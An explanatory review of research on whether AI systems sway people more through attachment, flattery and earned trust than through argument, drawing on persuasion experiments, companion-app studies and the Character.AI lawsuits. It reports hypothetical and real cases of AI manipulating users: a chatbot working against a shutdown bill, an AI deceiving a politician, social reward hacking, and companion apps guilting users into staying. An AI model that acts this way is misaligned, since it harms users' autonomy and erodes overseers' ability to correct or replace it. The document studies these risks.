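# Would AI influence come through emotional attachment and flattery rather than argument?

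## What does it mean for AI to influence people through attachment instead of argument?

An AI system influences a person when it leads them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about experiments at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives roughly this definition. Friends, newspapers and advertisers influence people in the same sense, mostly without harm. AI safety researchers worry in particular about a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from ours. Such a system may have no means of taking power by force, but people could still hand it power. A minister might let it run a department, engineers might switch off a safeguard on its advice, or voters might turn against the rules that restrain it.

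Writers disagree about how an AI system would influence people. The usual picture is a brilliant debater, but others expect something closer to a friend, a flatterer or a trusted adviser. The difference affects how people can respond and who is most exposed. Journalists can check the figures in a false argument and opponents can reply in public, but they may have nothing to check when the influence comes from a bond with a chatbot. The people most open to such a bond are probably those who spend long hours alone with the chatbot. Trust in a capable adviser would instead expose the busy officials and executives who delegate the most.

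The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in an interview that appeared as Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, considers dictatorships far more vulnerable than democracies. An AI that influences people one at a time gains most where one person makes the decisions. If it learned to manipulate an American president, it might still face resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

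### Four routes to one request

Imagine an AI system that aims to defeat a bill that would let a regulator shut down AI models it judges unsafe. The system is talking to a user who could write to her member of parliament about the bill.

The system might use argument, which here means giving reasons, facts or evidence, true or false, for a stated conclusion. For example, it might tell the user that hospitals would lose their diagnostic software under the bill, and quote three figures, one of them invented. The invented figure makes the argument dishonest, but it is still an argument, and she can look the figure up.

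Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot. Its signs include distress at separation, confiding in the chatbot and wanting to return to it. A chatbot relying on this bond might write to a user that a bill to regulate AI frightens it because the regulator could end their evenings together. That message hardly addresses the bill's merits, so if it sways the user, it does so because of who she feels is sending it.

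Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them more than the facts or their interests warrant. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of this problem. Suppose the user has complained about officials. The system replies that few people see the problem as clearly as she does, and that this bill is just the sort of meddling she complained about.

With earned trust, the user believes the system because its earlier advice proved useful, whether or not she feels attached to it. Over the past year it has caught an error in her tax return and found the right specialist for her father. When it now says in one line that the bill is badly drafted and offers a letter ready to send, she sends it.

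Real conversations mix these. Gausen gives the example of a system that uses its rapport with a user, or what it has learned through the relationship, to persuade more effectively. A chatbot that knows the user's sister is a nurse, for instance, might choose an argument about hospitals. Attachment and earned trust can also lead to dependence, where a person relies on an AI for comfort, advice or decisions and finds it hard to do without.

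In the flattery example, the system strengthened the user's existing dislike of regulators, whereas in the other three examples it steered her towards a view she had not held. A real case shows why this difference matters. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app (a product built for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot character). When he described his plan, the chatbot answered, "That's very wise." Harari retells the case in a New York Times essay, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), as a warning about intimacy, but he grants that the idea of killing the Queen was Chail's own.

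Strengthening people's existing opinions can do terrible harm, but it is a clumsy way to gain power, because a system that encourages every user in whatever they already think pushes different users in different directions. It would become a kind of steering if the system encouraged the bill's opponents more than its supporters. Public opinion as a whole would then shift, even though each user had only become more confident in the opinion she already held.

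### The case for the emotional route

Strangers are not very good at changing minds. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the era of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cites the small effects of political canvassing in the United States. It also argues that humans evolved among people who tried to manipulate them, so we should not expect a short conversation with an untrusted party to change anyone's behavior in important ways. Friends and partners probably have much more effect, although the essay acknowledges that data on this are hard to get. Time has limited such influence because one person can give close attention to only a few others, but a chatbot can give it to millions.

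People talk longer with a chatbot when they feel a bond with it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose designers optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. By the company's figures, it averaged 23, compared with nine in text conversations between humans, and had reached 660 million users by 2020. People who talk for that long also disclose a lot about themselves, and Harari points out in his essay that every disclosure makes it easier for a bot to refine its arguments.

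AI influences people through attachment when they accept what it says without checking because they feel close to it, much as we seldom ask a friend for sources. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, cite research showing that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and that closeness impairs judgement. They suggest that users may come to feel indebted to a chatbot, or want to please it.

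At this stage the request can be small. Burtell and Woodside imagine someone who watches a debate between two candidates and then messages a virtual romantic partner. The partner asks what they thought of it, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate's competence. This can be tailored to the person more closely than any advertisement. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, the effect doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the person trusts this source more than others and comes back before the effect wears off.

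Burtell and Woodside offer this as a possibility, without experimental evidence. They also say AI might be less persuasive than humans because it has no body or first-hand experience and because many people distrust new technology. They leave open whether people privately conform to a chatbot's views as they do to the views of those around them.

Kirk and colleagues examine in more detail why the bond forms. Earlier research found that people respond socially to a computer if it gives social cues, such as greetings and jokes, and seems to be the source of its messages rather than a channel for someone else's. A relationship also requires that each side's conduct affects the other, that neither side is replaceable, and that past interactions shape later ones. Chatbots that start afresh with every conversation lack most of these features, but memory, personalisation and the ability to carry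 out tasks for the user supply them.

They connect this with reward hacking, a known fault in machine learning in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean. In what they call social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. Developers normally assume that users have settled goals and can judge whether the system meets them. If the relationship alters both the goals and the judgement, the user can't reliably check the system.

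This explains well how a bond could weaken oversight, but it doesn't fully explain how an AI would gain power, because longer conversations and better ratings are not political ends. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. Some company, government or misaligned system would still have to use the bond for political ends.

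Harari has warned for several years that AI could form intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions. He gave this warning in an Economist essay written before the 2024 American election, as Warsaw Business Journal's *'AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization'* reported. By March 2024 he was calling AI a "social weapon of mass destruction", according to GZERO Media's *AI is a "social weapon of mass destruction" to humanity* (2024). He makes his fullest statement in a New York Times essay from September 2024. He argues that social media companies fought over attention and that the fight is now moving to intimacy. He calls intimacy "a powerful weapon" in politics because a close friend can sway us in ways that mass media cannot.

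More recently he has shifted his focus from what companies might do with such a weapon to what AI systems might do themselves. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an El País interview, he told Jiménez Barca (2026) that AI is an agent that makes decisions, not a tool. OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026) records his warning that AI systems could use their personal knowledge of users to steer the debate over AI's own rights.

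Harari proposes banning bots that pretend to be human. This would do little about attachment, because people grow attached to machines they know are machines. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of ELIZA, a simple chatbot built in the 1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Burtell and Woodside likewise expect labels to help only somewhat. They see a similar gap in advertising law. American regulators let sellers call something the best product ever, presumably because customers discount such claims from advertisers, but customers may not discount them from an assistant they trust.

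### Rival accounts: information and earned trust

Some researchers expect AI to influence people mainly through argument. In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, Olejnik predicts that AI will have unprecedented influence over beliefs by producing many factual-sounding claims, without needing to understand anyone's psychology or tailor its messages to individuals. On this view, the claims need not be accurate as long as they look substantial. The main support comes from large experiments, such as those Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

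*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, describes how an AI could persuade through earned trust. In its hypothetical, a busy politician's AI wrongly reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The AI has been right before, when the politician dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. Other evidence now seems to support the claim about the adviser, though much of it traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives only weak counterarguments. The politician believes the claim, as they have believed many other surprising things the AI told them that turned out to be true.

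The politician in this story relies on the adviser with the best record, which is normally sensible, and nobody in the story is in love with a chatbot. *Risks from AI persuasion* had described the same mechanism with an "assistant bot" that is reliably right about things the user can check, so the user comes to rely on it for things they can't. The essay also described a "companion bot", which after some months would sway its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. It gave each bot a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called these numbers "very made-up".

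One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* objected that the story is about deference to competence, not persuasion. The commenter added that human technical advisers often have biases too, and democracies have survived them. The reply was that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves, while an AI could advise many of them at once and summarise much of what they read. The commenter seems to be right about the name, since the scenario needs no special skill with words. But the scenario does satisfy Gausen's definition of influence, and a false belief that gets an honest adviser dismissed does the same damage whether we call the cause deference or persuasion.

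### What evidence would count

To show that AI influences people through attachment, a study has to find a change that lasts. Fondness for a chatbot is not enough, and neither is a change of opinion measured a minute after a conversation ends. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland, note that a person can appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour. Most studies of political persuasion by AI test only a single exchange, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they may also underestimate the effect of a long relationship.

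The change should also appear in people's behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money, as well as in the attitudes they report. Stating an opinion takes little effort, and people sometimes do it mainly to show which group they belong to. Finally, the user must not already have had the goal before talking to the AI, which rules out Chail's case.

The case of Blake Lemoine, which Harari discusses, as do Burtell and Woodside, comes closer. Google asked Lemoine, one of its engineers, to find out whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to believe that LaMDA was conscious and afraid of being turned off, took up its cause in public, though that was no part of his assignment, and lost his job in July 2022. Still, this is a single case with no comparison, Google had not meant LaMDA to convince him, and his sense of duty towards it came partly from his religious convictions.

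A controlled test would give people chatbots that differ in warmth, have each make the same request with the same facts, and check weeks later who had acted on it. The test would also have to vary the quality of the chatbots' earlier advice to separate attachment from earned trust. If attachment causes the influence, people will keep following a warm chatbot after it has given them bad advice. If earned trust causes it, they will follow a cold chatbot that has been right and stop once they catch it being wrong. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* doubts that extreme persuasion of individuals is a serious threat at present, but it calls for more research on dependence and the long-term influence of AI companions.

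## Does argument move people more than emotional appeals do?

In most experiments so far, AI systems change people's stated opinions more by giving facts and evidence than by telling stories or appealing to values, but that advantage disappears when researchers measure people's behavior.

In the largest experiment on opinions, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect was measured as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

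The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight strategies for each conversation. The plain prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Three other prompts asked for storytelling, evidence that similar people agree, and techniques from parliamentary debates. In moral reframing, the model tied the policy to the listener's moral values. In deep canvassing, it drew out the listener's views before arguing. The last prompt let it choose among all of these strategies.

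The information prompt did best, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Deep canvassing is the closest of the eight prompts to sympathetic listening, so its result is some evidence against the view that influence will come from a sympathetic listener. However, the conversations averaged only seven turns, and a model that spends the first few asking questions has less time to argue.

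Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. This lends little support to Harari's expectation that every disclosure helps a bot refine its arguments, although a short questionnaire reveals far less than months of confiding in a bot would.

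Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a model argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale, but by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Under that instruction, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy. For instance, it asked believers in a 9/11 plot to think of the victims and first responders.

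In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them. It still presented facts but did much less to build rapport, and belief fell by 11.6 points. Rapport therefore seems to have contributed little, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about six or seven points.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their result to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (uncertainty range 0.23 to 0.38). One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than ten under the others. At that rate, the difference between 10 and 25 claims corresponds to 4.5 points more persuasion, with a range of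 about 3.5 to 5.7.

This is an average association, not a law. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that produces more facts also changes the tone and structure of the model's writing. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, since at that rate 300 claims would move a person 90 points.

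The effect per claim differs in other experiments. When Costello and colleagues asked for shorter replies, the number of claims fell from about 26 to 18 per conversation. Based on the slope, the persuasive effect should have shrunk by roughly 2.6 points. Instead, belief in the conspiracy theories fell slightly further than it had with longer replies, and the uncertainty in the estimate allows for a loss of persuasive effect of at most 1.5 points. Conspiracy theories differ from policy questions, though, because a few well-chosen facts may be enough to answer a specific false claim.

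The most direct challenge comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested the same information prompt on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the prompt was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. With the information prompt, GPT-5 won over 11 percentage points more people than a placebo did, compared with 20 points more with the plain instruction.

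They then looked for what the successful conversations had in common. Citing sources and numbers had no association with attitude change. Urging a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, but this may be because chatbots suggest next steps mainly to people who are already changing their minds. The experiments also covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Even so, the results cast doubt on the claim that facts are always the best strategy.

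The best evidence that the volume of information matters is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

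A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly human speed and length. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction reduced its effect by 4.2 points and its claims by 25, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate in the *Science* study.

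The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how understood they felt by about seven. Human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Models become less accurate when they give this much information. In the *Science* study, 62% of the claims by that version of GPT-4o were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

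Participants in the expert comparison hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

### From opinions to actions

The main reason to look beyond these results is the gap between attitudes and behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

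In the first experiment, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 points over a control group that chatted about a neutral subject. People also gave the sponsoring organisation about 8p more of their bonus. In the second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, in which the model could draw on all the others, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them from small agreements to an explicit pledge (20.6 points).

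Emotional activation, another of the eight strategies, used vivid imagery, empathy and moral outrage to make people feel they had to act. It ranked below the top three but above information, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. It therefore got more signatures than information did, but the difference was at most 4.4 points and perhaps close to zero. The two best single strategies worked through planning and consistency, which are neither arguments about the issue nor emotional appeals.

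Effects on attitude and behaviour were not significantly correlated across the eight strategies (0.18) or across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (0.05). With so few conditions, a weak correlation could easily be missed, especially as the effects on signing were all fairly similar. But another result also suggests that the two effects are not linked. Where people said they had learned more, their attitudes shifted more, but they were no more likely to sign.

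Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI trying to defeat a bill could therefore concentrate on people who already oppose it.

Facts can still help get people to act. In the expert comparison, people gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus after an AI explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve than after talking to professional canvassers. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested no other AI strategy in that comparison, and people also rated the AI above the canvassers for stirring their emotions, so the result doesn't show that facts work better than emotional appeals.

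Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, gave 360 people one of eight versions of a charity chatbot. The versions differed in whether the bot reasoned emotionally or rationally, sounded optimistic or pessimistic, and was authoritative or deferential. The bot's overall personality had no detectable effect on donations, though with about 45 people per version the study could have missed a modest effect. People trusted the pessimistic bots less yet tended to give more after talking to them, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to be likeable to raise money.

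Since every strategy in the petition study worked fairly well, Hackenburg and colleagues think the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. If a campaign contacted a million people and 1% agreed to talk to its chatbot, those 10,000 conversations would yield about 1,620 extra signatures with the weakest strategy and 2,370 with the strongest. If 5% agreed, even the weakest strategy would yield 8,100. Attachment could therefore matter a great deal even if it didn't make a chatbot more persuasive, because people who are fond of a chatbot come back to it without being paid.

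### A warmer assistant

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether the same arguments work better from a friendlier chatbot, using 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that faced flooding, where experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier system. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

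The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In the warm version, it greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. In the contextualised version, it related its points to the person's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made it about seven points less persuasive, while adding both roughly restored the original effect. Warm and contextualised answers also differed in length and readability, and the separate effects of the two cues were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for these differences. Neither cue, alone or together, detectably changed decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

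People who trusted the assistant's competence shifted more, whereas those who reported more emotional trust shifted less. That fits influence through earned trust better than influence through attachment, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after people had decided, so the decision may have shaped the trust. The warmth they tested was also slight. A cheerful greeting from an unfamiliar assistant gives people little reason to feel attached to it, and some may have found the emojis out of place in a discussion of flood risk.

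Nearly all these experiments share a limit, which is that researchers paid people to talk briefly to a stranger, usually only once on any given issue. Conversations averaged nine minutes in the *Science* study and seven in the petition study, and the median policy debate in the expert comparison lasted 14. Much of the effect then faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

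These studies test emotional rhetoric, and a moving story from a stranger differs from a request by a companion that someone has confided in for a year. A companion app could renew its influence every evening, and none of these designs can measure what that would add. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. The experiments on sycophantic advice and a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, which acts like a friend or partner, come closer to the fear that Harari describes.

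## Does attachment to a chatbot change what people do?

People who grow attached to a chatbot return to it, and many protest when a company takes it away. There is much less evidence that they follow its suggestions on other matters, such as how to vote or where to give money.

### When a company changes a companion

In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users regarded their chatbot as a romantic partner, and it now deflected messages that it had answered affectionately in January. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study of Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterwards users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health, and more often mentioned having lost the companion's personality altogether. In March Luka restored the feature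 for users who had joined before February.

OpenAI met a similar protest in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Users campaigned to keep it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, so the campaign kept it available for about six more months.

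The same Reddit study also found a backlash against the switch to GPT-5, but weaker signs of loss than among Replika users. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to want the old version back.

An AI system that wanted to avoid being replaced would benefit from users like those who campaigned for GPT-4o. But they acted on their own wishes, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o set out to recruit them. The campaign's success also doesn't prove that they were attached to the model, since Coca-Cola's customers made the company bring back its old recipe in 1985. The campaign does show that users can make a developer reverse a decision about which model to run, at least for a while.

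### Character.AI

The most serious claims about companion apps concern Character.AI, where people create characters and talk to those made by others. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become emotionally attached to one of the app's characters. Other families also sued. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the suits alleged the chatbot encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm.

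In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Because these cases settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

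If the allegations are true, a bond with a chatbot can strongly influence a vulnerable person's decision to end their life. That would be reason enough to keep children away from such products, and in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. But the deaths served nobody's purpose, so even if the families' account is right, they don't show an AI or its operator steering someone towards a chosen end.

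Character.AI evidently found it easier to get people to come back than to get them to pay. It had 28 million active users, according to De Freitas, but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (The News International, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...*, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), putting its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each (KSL, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*).

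Character.ai named the winning bidders on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, backed by an investment fund, bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Neither sale is final, because a Delaware court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

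The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to an AI company's sale of users' conversations, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The records cover more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and the states said the proposed terms would not require the buyer to delete data on request. The company has since announced that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer.

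The sale will give a new owner control of users' favourite characters, including their instructions, and access to everything users have told them. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans to use the characters or this information for politics. But someone who wanted to influence people through attachment could buy characters that users are already attached to.

### Relief from loneliness

Companions also do some good. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session helped again, but the benefit did not build up.

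Other results are mixed. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who did not. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer every day, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. About 3% of Replika users in one survey said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves, but the survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they were right.

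### Staying after saying goodbye

Someone who says goodbye intends to leave, so a reply that keeps them talking has changed their behaviour. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes. Across three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations, so the keenest users are the most likely to give an app the chance to keep them talking.

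The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user on popular companion apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies used guilt, such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Others aroused curiosity, such as by offering the user a selfie. In some, the character acted out grabbing the user's wrist.

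In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That may still be little extra time, since people normally leave almost immediately after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive.

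This fully counts as steering, because the company profits from longer sessions and the user had been about to leave. But it is weak evidence about attachment, because the participants came from the general population and had no long history with the companion. Ordinary politeness and curiosity may have been enough to keep them chatting.

De Freitas suggests that a bond could add to the effect because we seek comfort from those we are close to and also feel a duty to comfort them when they seem distressed. A companion that begs a user to stay therefore makes leaving harder, since the user would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. He predicts that such appeals will work better on people with stronger attachment, but this has not been confirmed.

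For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, asked to be cared for and made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited largely through online communities and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from the study how common this behavior is or how many people stay in the relationship because of it.

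### Warmth as a dose

The best evidence on how a bond develops comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran two randomised trials with UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

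The researchers used a steering vector to vary the model's warmth in precise steps. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations, the values it computes internally while producing text. If h is the activations at one layer and v is the vector, the steered model uses h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the steering. The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies, so that adding it makes friendly replies more likely and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely.

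Each participant talked to Meta's Llama model with the steering strength, λ, set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model relationship-seeking, so that it showed emotion, disclosed things about itself and expressed investment in the user, while negative values made it cold and formal. Users can get a model to drop a personality set only by a written prompt, but in simulated tests the steered model barely changed when asked to behave differently.

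At first people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

People still showed stronger signs of attachment to the warm versions than to the cold ones. Separation distress, measured by how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, was 6.04 points higher. Scores for feeling understood were 10.34 points higher, and scores for reliance were 2.71 points higher. Separation distress also rose over the month for everyone, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

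Engagement and attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people are put off when a machine claims too much of a human life. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of 0.28. Commercial products were therefore approaching the level that produced the most attachment, whether or not anyone intended it.

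The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Participants randomly assigned to discuss personal matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss UK policy, perhaps partly because a conversation about someone's marriage produces more advice to follow than one about rail policy. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. This is some evidence against the idea that memory turns a chatbot into a companion.

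Using the warmer versions for a month brought no detectable improvement in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this benefit also faded. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

### Goodbyes, and the dispute over attachment

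Most of these measures are ratings, but the trial included one test of behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others. Participants with moderately warm models were the most likely to say goodbye, but many with the coldest model did too, so on average warm and cold versions did not differ significantly.

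The odds that people said goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation. That fits a growing bond, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. People may also say goodbye out of politeness, which some show even to machines they have no bond with.

De Freitas argues that people's bonds with AI companions show all four usual signs of attachment as psychologists define it. People stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to deal with the rest of life. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and they expected only a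 pet's death to be worse.

The evidence is strongest for distress at loss. People who expect to mourn are guessing about their own feelings, but Reddit posts after real changes also expressed distress. The evidence on comfort is weaker, because a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a stranger did, and people aren't attached to strangers. De Freitas considers the evidence for the fourth sign the most tentative. The surveys covered people who chose Replika and kept using it, so we can't infer from them what a typical user would feel.

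Addiction is harder to establish. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the model less while feeling sadder about parting from it, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. Warm models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people (about four percentage points), and one for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. But the classification depended only on the direction of each trend, so it may include people whose feelings barely changed. Addicts typically carry on despite harm, and the researchers found no clear harm from warmth itself. They think a better comparison may be habits that crowd out more worthwhile activities.

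Whether people come back matters more for influence than the label does. Participants who had used the warm versions were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The potential audience is large, since a third of participants in the main trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

### Steering someone who is already attached

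The case for the emotional route depends on whether a chatbot can use an existing bond to change someone's views or actions, and no known trial shows that it can.

Every week, participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also talked with the model about moral dilemmas, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to carry on with the study. If people with warm models gave more to charity than people with cold ones, and the gap widened over the month, that would be good evidence that a growing bond adds persuasive power. The researchers left these results for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared. They also recorded support for each policy before and after the model argued for it, but left this out of their main findings.

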